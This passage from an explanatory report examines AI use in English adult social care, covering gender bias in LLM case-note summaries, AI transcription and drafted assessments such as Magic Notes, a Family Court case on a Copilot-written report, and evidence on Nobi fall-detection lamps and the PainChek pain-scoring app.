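Rickman argues that summaries like Gemma's could lead to less care for women, because councils allocate care by need and the summaries may make a woman's needs seem less serious to a worker. The study didn't observe any care decisions, so it didn't test whether this happens.

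| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model understates a woman's needs compared with a man's | Rickman found this for Gemma, on average |
| Her council's tool uses such a model | Unknown |
| Her social worker relies on the summary | Plausible, because some records span decades |
| The wording changes the worker's view of her needs | Only indirect, from research on how professionals respond to the way records present information |
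| That view survives a visit to her home | None |
| Her recorded needs affect her hours | Strong, because eligibility and budgets depend on them |

Suppose a worker reads that Ruth washes herself, and so doesn't ask how long it takes her. If Ruth would otherwise have received half an hour's help every morning, she loses three and a half hours of help a week.

The weakest step in the argument is from the summary to what the worker then records. Rickman accepts that meeting someone should reduce the effect of a misleading summary but thinks it optimistic to expect a visit to remove it entirely. That seems right, but nobody has measured how much remains. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly argues that a medical model given a patient's demographic details may add assumptions to its explanation that influence a clinician, even when its final answer stays the same. Researchers could test whether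 the summaries influence social workers by giving one group the man's summary and another the woman's, then asking both how many hours of care the person needs.

The evidence is slightly better on what happens when a second AI reads a summary, for example to draft a care plan. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of six families of models, cites earlier research on emergency triage which found that stigmatising language about a patient made models recommend less aggressive treatment, and that the effect grew with the amount of such language. The effect may not carry over to Gemma's summaries of women, which were more often vague than stigmatising.

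### Google's reply and newer models

Google said its teams would examine the findings, according to Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* (2025). According to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*, Google also pointed out that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma, which was in its third by the time of the reply. The article adds that Google had never suggested using Gemma for medical purposes.

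The point about age is reasonable, because Rickman used versions of Gemma and Llama 3 with 7 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. But a newer model isn't necessarily fairer, since Gemma showed more gender differences than two models five years older. The point about medical use is weaker, because Gemma is openly available, so a software company can build it into a care product without Google's involvement.

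The Technology Magazine article also claims that the AI systems used by more than half of England's councils are underplaying women's health problems. The study doesn't show this. LSE's press release says that over half of councils use LLMs, but that it is unclear which models they use. A council's transcription tool might run on Gemma, Llama 3 or a model Rickman didn't test.

Llama 3's good result doesn't make it safe for every purpose either. Rickman cites another study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content. A systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, found that 15 of 16 studies of gender bias detected some, though researchers may be less likely to publish a test that finds none.

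Repeating the test should be fairly easy. Rickman released the code in November 2024, along with about 400 artificial case notes that gave results consistent with the real ones, but nobody seems to have published a repeat on care records with newer models. Research in this field is often out of date by the time it appears. For example, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues tested GPT-4o in July 2024 and published the results in June 2026, in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*.

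In a summary for the public, Rickman recommends that councils test LLMs for bias and suggests that the government may need to legislate to ensure they do. Councils don't seem to be testing enough yet. Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), a law firm's comment on interviews with social workers, reports that care organisations aren't fully assessing risks such as bias.

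### Ethnicity, disability and other characteristics

The closest later study of summaries looked at race and gender, but not at care. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had LLMs summarise interviews in which 154 Black and white Americans told their life stories. In some runs they also told the model the speaker's race and gender, to see whether this changed its choice of themes. They found racial and gender bias, including stereotypes against men expressing emotion. One Black speaker described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, and a model summarised this as hating white people. A similar mistake in a care record could make a care worker wary of someone before meeting them.

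Evidence from hospitals is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes an audit of emergency triage in which a psychiatric history, homelessness, age or drug use changed a patient's priority in harmful ways, but race and language did not. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a larger study that covered 1,000 emergency cases and 31 social and demographic labels and found systematic differences in urgency and in mental health referrals.

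Rickman knew each person's recorded ethnicity, and taking it into account hardly changed the gender results. But Rickman didn't swap ethnicity in the records, so the study can't show whether Gemma treats Bangladeshi and white British people alike. Swapping ethnicity is harder than swapping gender. If a tester changes "white British" to "Bangladeshi" but leaves in a Methodist chapel and an English surname, the model may respond to the unusual combination. If the tester changes those details as well, the two records differ in more than ethnicity.

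Disability is even harder to test for, because it is often the reason a person needs care. If a tester deletes a woman's blindness from her record, her summary should change. But a tester could add a diagnosis that doesn't affect her current needs, such as depression she recovered from 30 years ago, and check whether the model still describes her broken hip the same way.

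## AI transcription and drafted assessments in English councils

The models in the London study summarised records that social workers had already written. AI transcription tools work from the conversation itself, so their output can become the first written account of a person's needs. The best known in English social care is Magic Notes, made by the social enterprise Beam. In February 2025, 85 UK councils were using it, according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the campaign group CARE, gives the same number a year later for all such tools combined. The total is probably higher now, because other councils use Microsoft Copilot or a tool that comes with their case management software.

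### From a conversation to a draft assessment

The tools differ in detail, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. The social worker asks the person's permission and starts recording. In Suffolk, according to the supplier's account, System C's *Supporting social workers with Liquidlogic FormFlow AI Assistant at Suffolk County Council*, staff could do this at the start of a home visit instead of writing notes.
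2. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript.
3. An LLM turns the transcript into a summary and a list of suggested actions, following prompts that the council has agreed.
4. If the social worker needs an assessment, the LLM follows a template and sorts the conversation under the headings of the council's form.
5. The social worker edits the draft and copies it into the council's case system.

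Anyone who has the recording can check the transcript against it. Kingston Council's pilot found the transcripts more than 96% accurate, though the tool had trouble with names, repetition and background noise, according to the children's charity Coram (2025). If that means 96 words in every 100 were correct, a 35-minute conversation of about 5,000 words would contain up to 200 wrong ones. Most would do no harm, but a missing "not" could reverse the meaning of a sentence.

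The drafted assessment is harder to check because there is no single correct version. The template also has headings for topics, such as medication, that may not have come up in the conversation. A social worker would leave those sections blank or ring the person back, but an LLM may write something plausible there.

Some staff dictate to the tool by themselves after a visit. A social worker with ADHD, dyslexia and arthritis told researchers that dictating for 20 minutes about what the person being assessed had said, and her own thinking, at least halved the time an assessment took her. The recording contains both her memory of the person's words and her own conclusions, and the draft may not distinguish between them.

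### What Ruth said and what the draft adds

An inference is a statement in an AI output that goes beyond what anyone said or recorded, such as a judgement of risk or motive. Suppose a social worker visits Ruth and records the conversation. The following four lines from the AI's draft assessment are invented for illustration, and each appears with what Ruth said and what the social worker made of it.

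| Ruth said | The tool wrote | The social worker concluded |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't bother with the bath now. I have a wash at the sink." | Ruth prefers to wash at the sink. | She can't climb into the bath and would like to. |
| "I eat very well, thank you." | Ruth eats well. | There was hardly any food in the kitchen, so she may not be eating enough. |
| "I'd sooner be dead than go into a home." | Ruth expressed suicidal thoughts. | She badly wants to stay at home. When asked, she said she had no thought of harming herself. |
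| "The white one's for my heart. Or is that the other one?" | Ruth understands what her medication is for. | She mixes up her tablets and may need help with them. |

The line about the sink presents something Ruth can't do as something she has chosen. Washing counts towards eligibility, so that one verb could reduce the help she gets, although describing a preference looks harmless and even respectful.

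The line about food accurately reports what Ruth said, with almost no inference, and is misleading only because the tool had no information about the kitchen. The other two lines are judgements, one about risk and one about understanding. A manager who read them without having met Ruth might worry about the wrong thing.

The social worker's conclusions are also inferences and may be wrong, but she was in the room, could ask Ruth another question, and can give her reasons if challenged. A good record would show which statements came from Ruth, which from the software and which from the social worker. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, a briefing for the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE) (Lacey, 2026), found people in the sector worried that these boundaries were unclear and that a summary may influence a professional's judgement even when she remains formally accountable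 for the decision.

Users of Magic Notes have described the problem similarly. One told researchers that it used to make quite a few assumptions about people's needs or their understanding of things, and another said it was "almost making professional judgements". They were using the 2024 version, which seems to have been improving already, since the first user said "used to". Still, any summary involves some inference, because shortening a conversation requires deciding what mattered in it.

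Stephen Morgan, who runs social work for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, disagrees to some extent. In CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a webinar, he compares Magic Notes to a Dictaphone with a typist built in, and says his council doesn't ask it to analyse anything. That is a fair description of the transcript. But he also says that after a supervision meeting the tool produces a list of actions, and a typist wouldn't normally decide which remarks in an hour's conversation were actions. (Summaries can also describe men's and women's needs differently, as the London study found for one model.)

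### The Swindon pilot and other time savings

The figures that councils and ministers quote most often come from Swindon. Between April and July 2024, 19 social workers and one leadership support officer used Magic Notes in 184 meetings. Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024) gives these averages for a Care Act assessment:

| | Before | With Magic Notes | Reduction |
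|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 1 hour 30 minutes | 35 minutes | 61% |
| Write-up | 4 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes | 63% |
| Total | 5 hours 30 minutes | 2 hours 5 minutes | 62% |

The council's headline figure, a 63% cut in administrative time, matches the write-up row. That is a large saving, and staff liked the tool. A dyslexic social worker said it reduced anxiety and stopped their thoughts from getting stuck.

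The pilot was small, though. It covered twenty people and 184 meetings over four months, or about nine meetings each, and some of those weren't Care Act assessments. According to Socitm's *Magic Notes for adult social care*, the evaluation used baseline timings and staff surveys, so it compared staff with themselves at an earlier date. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the tool and how much from other causes, such as simpler cases. The starting point is also in some doubt, because Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers* gives the old write-up time as "up to" four hours. If the usual time was three hours, the saving would be 50%.

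Other councils report savings of a similar size. Ealing calculated 44 to 50%, and the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* reports 50 to 60% for case notes and assessments. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin* reports a 46% cut in weekly administration among 20 staff in children's services. The tools probably do save time, but pilots may attract the people who will benefit most. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 staff and let them decide whether to use the tool. About 300 now use it regularly, and their average saving wouldn't necessarily apply to the other 800.

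The largest published evaluation of Magic Notes covered 91 staff in Swindon, Barnet and Camden, who rated it 4.26 out of 5 on average. Beam commissioned the evaluation, and two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, carried it out and also interviewed 11 practitioners. It is good evidence that users like the tool, but weaker evidence that the records are accurate, because a rating from the person who made a record doesn't show whether the record is right.

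### Thirty-five minutes with Ruth

In Swindon, the tools saved 3 hours 25 minutes on each assessment, but 55 minutes of that came from the social worker's time with the person. Proportionally, the conversation shrank almost as much as the paperwork did, although councils say the tools give staff more time with people.

Some of those 55 minutes were probably no loss. Morgan's staff estimated that writing notes by hand took up 30 to 40% of the time in some complex meetings. If the same was true of a 90-minute assessment, removing the writing would save at most 36 minutes, leaving at least 19 of the 55 unexplained. Perhaps the pilot's cases were simpler, or staff no longer worked through the form question by question.

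Ruth might prefer the short version. Ninety minutes is a long time for a woman with arthritis and early dementia to answer questions, and her answers may get less reliable as she tires. She would also be talking to someone who looks at her instead of at a laptop. Several practitioners told the Turing researchers that their conversations had improved for this reason.

But people don't always mention the most important thing first. Ruth might admit only after an hour, once she trusts the social worker, that she sleeps in her armchair because she can't manage the stairs. Maxim Topaz, a nursing professor at Columbia University, says in TechTarget's *AI scribes may miss critical SDOH data* that American patients often mention social needs quietly, indirectly or in a second language, and sometimes don't put them into words at all. In a shorter visit the social worker also has less time to notice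 that nobody has slept in the bed, which a microphone can't pick up.

Social workers could use the saved time to visit Ruth again on another day, which would give a better picture of someone whose condition varies, or to see the next person on the waiting list. One manager wanted to find out whether social workers could do two home visits a day instead of one, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, and one social worker reported seeing four times as many people a month. The British Association of Social Workers has asked whether the time will be spent on relationships or bigger caseloads. Morgan says he ruled out bigger caseloads from the start because his staff were already too busy.

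Extra visits may be the greater benefit for someone who has waited nine months, even if they look like a cost-cutting measure. If a pilot reports only the hours saved, readers can't tell how the council divided them between Ruth and the people waiting behind her.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews

In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that researches the effects of AI on society, published the most detailed study of what happens in practice. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation, the research covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that the 39 interviews were mostly with social workers but also included senior managers and outside experts, though news reports often describe the research as a study of 39 social workers. Interviews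 can show what kinds of error occur, but not how often.

In the most serious error, a tool's draft indicated that a person had suicidal thoughts, although the conversation hadn't touched on the subject. CARE writes that false warnings of this kind have appeared in official records, but in the case Bruff described, the social worker noticed the passage and deleted it before it entered the record. Other drafts contained wrong names or what one user called "gibberish". Some included remarks about the weather or a pet when the subject was a child's distress at her parents' arguments. One social worker called a tool's wording about the children in her care "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

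These errors probably affect some people more than others. Bruff cited academic evidence that transcription works less well for people with certain accents or speech impediments, and for people whose first language isn't English. Guillaud (2026), in *La transcription automatique en ses limites*, reports a similar view from Charlotte Blease, who studies AI in healthcare at Uppsala University and expects more mistakes when several people are talking or the patient has a complicated history. Both are common in adult social care. If Omar's stroke has slurred his speech and his wife keeps finishing his sentences, an average accuracy of 96% is a poor guide to the accuracy of his transcript.

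Social workers varied widely in how they checked drafts. Some went through every draft line by line and saved no time. Others read for two minutes, looked for glaring errors and pasted the text into the council's system. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), by one of Bruff's colleagues, also describes some checks that took minutes and others that took hours. Nobody said they had left errors in their own records, but they couldn't have reported errors they hadn't noticed. People had seen errors in colleagues' records, including one child's file with wrong names and a conversation about a cat.

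It also makes the time savings harder to interpret, because the people who save the most time may be the ones who check the least. A council that measured only time would count them as its most successful users.

Social workers were responsible for the result almost everywhere. Councils and suppliers relied on the idea of a "human in the loop", a professional who reads and corrects the draft. Social workers accepted this as part of their job, as the report extract in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* shows, but they differed widely on what it required. The researchers warned that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for a tool's mistakes.

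It is reasonable to hold a social worker responsible for a sentence she has read and approved, because she was there and is best placed to say whether Ruth mentioned suicide. But she usually didn't choose the tool, the template or how much time she has for checking. If a template regularly records things people can't do as things they prefer not to do, she can correct Ruth's record, but only the council or the supplier can fix the template. Bruff said it was currently unclear who would be accountable if such an error led to a wrong decision about someone's care.

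Councils' evaluations focused on efficiency. A social worker told the researchers that her team mostly discussed how people used the tool and how much time it saved, "rather than a quality aspect". Managers were under pressure to show a return on the money. A few councils evaluated the tools thoroughly and involved people with experience of care, and others wanted to but couldn't afford it. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute's view that current approaches to ethics and evaluation are "limited and light-touch". Kingston's accuracy figure is a partial exception, but it concerned the transcript. If the LLM added the invented suicidal thoughts after transcription, checking the transcript alone would not have caught them.

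Social workers in the same interviews also described benefits. Some were finishing work at five for the first time in years, and one couldn't imagine doing the job without the tool. Estimates of the time saved ranged from two or three minutes here and there to half of all document work.

### Permission to record

Ruth will probably agree if a social worker asks to record her, but her consent may not be free or informed. She needs the council's help and may not want to seem difficult. She may also think she is agreeing only to be recorded, when the software will also draft her assessment.

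Consent was the most prominent theme in Lacey's briefing of August 2026. Lacey describes the briefing as emerging intelligence, not a formal study. It draws on four discussions with technology suppliers, two with other organisations in the sector, and one meeting attended by 54 people from councils and related roles. The briefing therefore can't show how common a concern is, and the suppliers had an interest in the answers. But it is a good guide to what councils had not yet worked out.

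One problem is that councils use "consent" for two different things. The first is a lawful basis for processing personal data. Consent is only one such basis, and a council may instead rely on its legal duty to assess people, though it must still tell Ruth what it is doing with her data. The second is the permission a social worker may ask of Ruth out of politeness and because a recorder might upset her. Lacey found councils taking different approaches and asking what a person has to understand for their consent to be meaningful. TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *AI in social care* (2026) records that the government has since published guidance.

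Mental capacity complicates consent to recording. A person has capacity for a decision if they can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate a choice. Suppose a social worker is assessing whether Ruth can decide to sell her house. Ruth might well be able to agree to a recording even if she can't decide about the house. If she can't agree to the recording either, someone has to decide for her whether to use the tool.

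The draft could also distort the assessment. Suppose Ruth takes a long time to answer, loses the thread twice and understands only after the social worker rephrases the question. A summary might read "Ruth understands that she would have to move", which is true of the end of the conversation but leaves out the most important evidence, her difficulty in reaching that understanding. Swindon's staff used Magic Notes for mental capacity assessments in 2024. Two years later, people in Lacey's discussions were still asking whether anyone should use such tools for this purpose, and with what safeguards.

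Recording itself can harm some people. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace researchers that they wouldn't use a transcription tool with a person who had paranoia or schizophrenia, and that children who had been through police interviews could find being recorded distressing. Some councils have banned the tools from statutory work, and some police forces won't allow them in joint meetings with social workers and children.

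Many people don't object to the tools in principle. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, gave 1,127 carers in England one of three versions of the same needs assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, a tool took the notes and the social worker checked the summary. The third also used a tool but didn't mention a check.

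Carers judged the unchecked version much less fair on almost every measure. They rated the checked version higher than handwritten notes for transparency and for collecting enough information for a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating someone as a person. The survey asked carers about an imaginary case, so people who depend on the care themselves might answer differently. Carers also couldn't know from the survey how long the check took, and their approval presumably depends on the check being more than a formality.

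### Learning to write an assessment

Deskilling means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. Lacey's contributors worried about this most for students and newly qualified social workers, who might use AI before learning to record and analyse a case themselves.

The concern is plausible because writing an assessment is partly a way of thinking through the case. To write "Ruth can't use the bath", a social worker has to decide whether that is true and what her evidence is. If the draft already reads "Ruth prefers to wash at the sink", she has to notice that something is wrong with a fluent and reasonable sentence. This is harder for someone who has never written such a sentence herself than for an experienced social worker, who can compare it with hundreds of her own assessments.

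This is still an unproven worry, because nobody in these discussions had yet measured whether social workers who use the tools get worse at assessment. Staff with dyslexia may even get better at it, if they spend less effort on sentences and more on the case. A ban wouldn't necessarily protect trainees, since Lacey's contributors thought it might push people towards using AI without telling anyone. A council could instead ask new staff to write some assessments unaided and then compare them with the tool's drafts.

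### A court rejects a generated report

In autumn 2026, in *Cornwall Council v M and F*, a Family Court judge considered how much weight to give an AI-written social work report. The council wanted care orders for three children, and an independent social worker had written several reports as an expert witness. *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the judgment as apparently the first English decision to look in detail at an expert's use of AI.

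The expert had used Microsoft Copilot but hadn't mentioned it in her original report. She later explained that it had helped her organise information and draft, and that she had checked everything. But two of her later reports still contained Copilot's comments on its own wording, including one that a shorter version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. In court she said that Copilot had generated the whole of one report from her notes, but that the opinions were hers.

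The judge had no significant objection to transcription or help with spelling and grammar, which he or she considered lower risk than generating an entire report. The notes were the expert's own, but the software supplied the analysis, structure and subheadings, and the report didn't sound like the woman who gave evidence. The judge accepted that there is a sliding scale between the two kinds of use, and that it isn't always easy to tell help with presentation from authorship. The leftover comments showed that nobody had checked the reports properly.

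The court gave her evidence little weight, partly because of her use of AI and partly because the judge found the evidence lacking in rigour and clarity of thought. The case therefore doesn't show how a court would treat a careful expert who used the same method. The reports also had other problems, and it wasn't clear whether these came from Copilot or from her notes.

A council's needs assessment isn't expert evidence, and the judgment doesn't set rules for it, but the distinction is still useful. Transcribing Ruth's conversation would be at the low-risk end of the scale, and generating her whole assessment would be much closer to the high-risk end. Summaries are harder to place. The experts' guidance that the judge referred to lists summarising information as low risk. That may be right for a long technical document, but it seems too low for a conversation with Ruth, where the summary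 can introduce the inferences.

In a report of 29 October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, said experts should declare any AI use that generated *or influenced* the substance of their evidence, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). Society for Computers and Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* adds that influence can include the choice of which facts to emphasise, and that checking the final text for obvious errors wouldn't show whether this had happened. A social worker could likewise correct every false statement in Ruth's draft and still adopt the software's emphasis.

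Some assessments end up in court. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of these tools is affecting the integrity of written documents and creates significant risks for family justice. A judge can question a witness whose report sounds odd, but most needs assessments never reach a judge. The person best placed to notice anything odd in them is the person being assessed.

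### Handwritten notes also go wrong

It is fairer to compare the tools with the imperfect records councils had before them. A social worker who writes up three visits on a Friday afternoon will forget things. Like the tools, she may fill the gaps by inference, writing down what people in Ruth's position usually need, and the record won't show that she did.

In Topaz's study of home healthcare in the United States, staff left about half of the problems that came up during visits out of the patient's record, along with about a fifth of the actions discussed. They did so mostly because they considered them outside the immediate scope of the visit. American home nursing differs from an English needs assessment, but English social workers probably don't record everything either. Some social workers in the Ada Lovelace interviews said that the tools recorded things they would otherwise have forgotten.

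Topaz doesn't conclude that AI will solve the problem. The software works from the same conversation and chooses what to include, so a need can be missed in the conversation or left out of the draft. The two methods may also fail in different ways. A tired social worker mostly leaves things out, while an LLM can also add a suicidal thought that nobody mentioned. Which does more harm depends on the case. Ruth could lose some of her care because of an omission, or face unnecessary questions and restrictions because of an invented risk.

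A council could compare the methods by recording a set of visits, having social workers write up half by hand and half with the tool, and asking someone who doesn't know which is which to check every assessment against the recording. The checker would count what each assessment left out and what it added that wasn't in the recording. No published pilot seems to have included this comparison, although it would cost little more than timing the paperwork.

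The same recording could help Ruth, because she or her daughter could check the transcript to see whether she really said that she preferred the sink. Lacey's contributors also saw transcripts as a way to settle disputes. But this works only if the council keeps the transcripts, and Topaz says that most American medical systems delete the audio and transcript soon after producing the note. Deleting them protects Ruth's privacy, since an hour of talk about her body, her money and her family is sensitive, but it also removes the best evidence she would have if the assessment was wrong.

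## Sensors, pain scoring and the balance between safety and freedom

A sensor in Ruth's bed would show within a few nights that she sleeps in her armchair, which an audio recording won't reveal. Sensors collect evidence around the clock, and carers often act on it straight away. An alert can determine whether somebody comes in when Ruth gets up at 3 a.m., and a pain score can affect whether a man who can't describe his pain gets a painkiller.

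### From a movement to an alert

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) lists sensors that track movement, sound, breathing and changes in how a person walks. Acoustic sensors pick up disturbances at night, so staff don't have to keep waking people by opening doors to check on them.

The Nobi lamp, a ceiling light with a camera inside, is one of the best-documented products in English care homes. Two accounts describe the steps it follows: TSA's *AI Preventing 84% of Falls, Reducing NHS pressures and Empowering Care Teams*, a case study from a care technology trade body, and *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria*, by Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues.

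1. For the first few weeks the lamp runs in "learning mode". It maps the room and records movements, including falls, but sends no alerts.
2. Staff choose the settings for each resident. The lamp can alert them only to falls, or also when the person sits on the edge of the bed, gets up or leaves the room.
3. When the resident gets up at night, a soft light comes on. If staff have switched on that alert, a message goes to their phones.
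4. If the software classifies a movement as a fall, the lamp plays a spoken question asking whether the person has fallen. Anything except a clear "no" triggers an alert.
5. A carer goes to the room. Staff can then look at images from the 15 seconds before and after the fall to see what caused it and whether the person hit their head.

Residents can choose full images, a stick figure or no images.

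The fourth step is a problem for people with dementia. One resident on blood thinners got up after a fall and told staff it hadn't happened. Telling the lamp something similar might have stopped the alert. Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third* describes a narrower trigger, either silence or a call for help. A confused reply such as "Where's my mother?" would set off an alert under TSA's description but perhaps not under the university's.

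The software also can't determine why someone is on the floor. In one home it reported a fall when a man with Parkinson's disease had knelt to look for something under his bed.

### The 84% claim and a larger study

The best-known figure for the lamps, an 84% reduction in falls, comes from a single care home, Hartland House in Cumbria. ITV News' *New AI lamps helping reduce residents' falls in care homes in Cumbria* (2024) reported it after four months of use. TSA's case study doesn't give the number of falls or the method used to calculate the reduction. A drop from 25 falls to 4, for example, would be an 84% reduction, and one resident moving out could account for much of it.

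The home put its first lamps in the eight bedrooms whose residents fell most. People chosen when they are falling often tend to fall less later anyway, for example because an infection clears up. It is unclear whether the 84% covers those eight rooms or all 31 bedrooms. TSA still applied that percentage to the 600,000 falls that it says UK care homes report each year, and concluded that the lamps could prevent 1,381 falls a day.

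Capstick and colleagues studied a much larger scheme, with 800 lamps in homes that had many falls or ambulance calls. They compared falls while the lamps were in learning mode with falls after staff switched on the alerts. Among 628 residents who experienced both, falls dropped by about 32%, after adjusting for the date and for differences between residents. The average had been 1.85 falls per resident a month. The results came out in May 2026, but the government's guidance of September 2026 still links to a case study that reports the 84% figure.

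The lamps counted falls in both periods, which is a strength. In an earlier study of 87 rooms in Suffolk, recorded falls rose after the lamps were installed, probably because the lamps detected falls that nobody had seen. THIIS's *NHS evaluation links AI-enabled lighting with fewer falls-related hospital admissions* leads with a different result from the same study: up to 75% fewer hospital visits.

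However, the falls analysis had no control group. Learning mode came first for everyone and lasted 36 days on average, so some residents may still have been recovering from the bad spell that led to them being given a lamp. Staff were also being trained during those weeks. The lamps' maker supplied the falls data, and the NHS staff who ran the scheme co-wrote the report, though university researchers did the analysis.

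One home, Kendal, did compare 21 rooms that had lamps with 80 that didn't. Falls in the home rose from 117 in the three months before installation to 151 in the three months after, and the rise was smaller in the rooms with lamps. The lamps may have prevented some falls, but the comparison can't rule out that alerts drew night staff towards the rooms with lamps and away from the others.

The researchers compared ambulance calls with those from 371 other homes. Trips to hospital fell by 24% in homes with lamps, and total call-outs by 23%, although the second result could more easily be due to chance. These effects are surprisingly large, given that only about 22% of rooms had lamps. If falls in those rooms dropped by a third and nothing else changed, the rooms would have to account for about 70% of a home's call-outs to explain reductions of this size. At Kendal, the rooms with lamps had accounted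 for roughly 36% of falls.

Part of the reduction may therefore come from the images. Managers said staff used to call an ambulance after any unwitnessed fall by someone on blood thinners, in case of a head injury. Staff could now check the images to see whether the person had hit their head.

There is better evidence that the lamps bring help faster. The average time before staff reached a resident fell from 11 minutes to 3, which matters because lying on the floor for a long time can cause dehydration and pressure injuries. Across the larger scheme, the longest wait with alerts switched on was six hours. Unless that was a recording error, it contradicts TSA's claim that the lamps reduced long waits to zero.

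Capstick and colleagues also reviewed 29 earlier studies and reports on fall detection devices, most of which found no significant reduction in falls. The figures for acoustic monitoring need the same caution as the 84%. The Care Home Environment's *Award-winning North London project sees falls cut by 87 per cent* covers ten homes, but the figure in its text is "up to" 87% and applies only to falls at night.

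A proper trial would randomly assign homes to get the lamps or carry on as before. Assigning individual residents would work less well, because the same night staff look after everyone. If it seems unfair to leave some homes out, researchers could give the lamps to all of them in a random order and compare those that have them with those still waiting. They would need to count falls the same way in both groups, and record injuries, how much residents walk, how they sleep and what they think of being watched.

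### A pain score from a face and a checklist

Some people get up at night because they are in pain, and a person with advanced dementia may not be able to say so. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* notes that poorly managed pain can lead to agitation, aggression or refusal of care. Staff may then treat the behaviour without recognising the pain that caused it.

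PainChek is a phone app that scores pain. A carer points the camera at the person's face, and the software checks for nine muscle movements, such as a lowered brow or a wrinkled nose. The carer then answers yes-or-no questions about other signs, including sounds, movement and behaviour. The score is the number of signs present, out of 42. A score of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild, 12 to 15 moderate, and 16 or more severe.

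According to Innolitics, which publishes US regulatory data, the device is meant to supplement other evidence, not to make a diagnosis alone. After seeing the score, a nurse or doctor still has to decide whether to give pain relief, and someone should repeat the assessment afterwards to see whether it worked.

Frank is an invented care home resident with dementia. The software detects three facial movements and his carer ticks eight other signs, which gives a score of 11, or mild pain. A different carer also counts his pacing, which raises the score to 12, or moderate pain. The AI can contribute at most nine of the 42 points, so most of the score depends on what a carer notices and whether she thinks Frank is pacing because he is in pain or because he wants to go out.

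Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, tested the app on 103 residents of US nursing homes. Two people assessed each resident without knowing each other's results, one with PainChek and the other with the Abbey Pain Scale, an established observational scale.

| Level of pain | Agreement between the two tools | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 75.5% |
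| Mild | 69.1% | 89% |
| Moderate | 75% | 82.8% |
| Severe | 83.3% | 38.3% |

If "predictive value" has its usual meaning here, only about four in ten of PainChek's severe scores matched a severe score on the Abbey scale. The researchers attribute this to how rarely anyone was in severe pain. But PainChek gave more consistent results than the Abbey scale when repeated, scoring 0.73 against 0.59, where 1 is perfect.

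The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, identifies risks in both underestimating and overestimating pain. A score that is too low could leave Frank in pain, while one that is too high could lead to treatment he doesn't need. Strong painkillers can also make him drowsy and more likely to fall.

More fundamentally, nobody knows how much pain these residents were really in. Agreement between two observational scales is reassuring, but both could miss the same person's pain. Two of the study's five authors worked for PainChek. Babicova, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents*, used the same comparison scale. *Associations between facial expressions and observational pain* found that three facial expressions, including cheek raising, had no significant link with the pain score. It concluded that the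 facial analysis was promising, but that human observers needed to check it further before anyone used it for clinical decisions.

Nobody seems to have published results by skin tone. PainChek announced that the app performed consistently across age, gender, race and ethnicity in the US study of 103 people. But race is only a rough guide to skin tone, and any minority group in a study of that size would be small. Four of the five homes were in Iowa, according to PainChek's *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*. A larger test is feasible. *Invariance of the PAINAD Scale Between the Black and White Residents* (Resnick, Van Haitsma and colleagues, 2021) tested an observational pain scale, scored by a carer or clinician without AI, on 553 nursing home residents, 30% of them Black.

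The results may not apply to people with some diagnoses either. The trial's registration, *PainChek® US Validation Nursing Home Study*, excluded people who were partly or completely unable to show facial expressions. Parkinson's disease often stiffens the face, and a stroke can paralyse part of it. For someone with either condition, a low facial score might only mean that their face doesn't move much.

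### What a falls count leaves out

In the lamp study, residents aged 95 and over fell about 70% less often than those under 65. The researchers suggest that the oldest residents may have been less mobile and so had fewer opportunities to fall. A low fall count could mean that a person walks safely or that they no longer walk.

Kendal's manager described a resident who kept taking his suitcase out of the wardrobe, forgetting about it and falling over it. Staff saw this in the lamp's images and asked his family to take the suitcase away. The decision probably spared him some falls and may have been right. But the manager talked about it only as removing a hazard and didn't mention why the man wanted his suitcase.

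Residents' quality-of-life scores did not change significantly after the lamps arrived. The questionnaire, the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, but not privacy. Just over half of managers thought residents' wellbeing had improved. The researchers didn't interview the residents, and they recommend that future studies include residents' views.

### Frank at three in the morning

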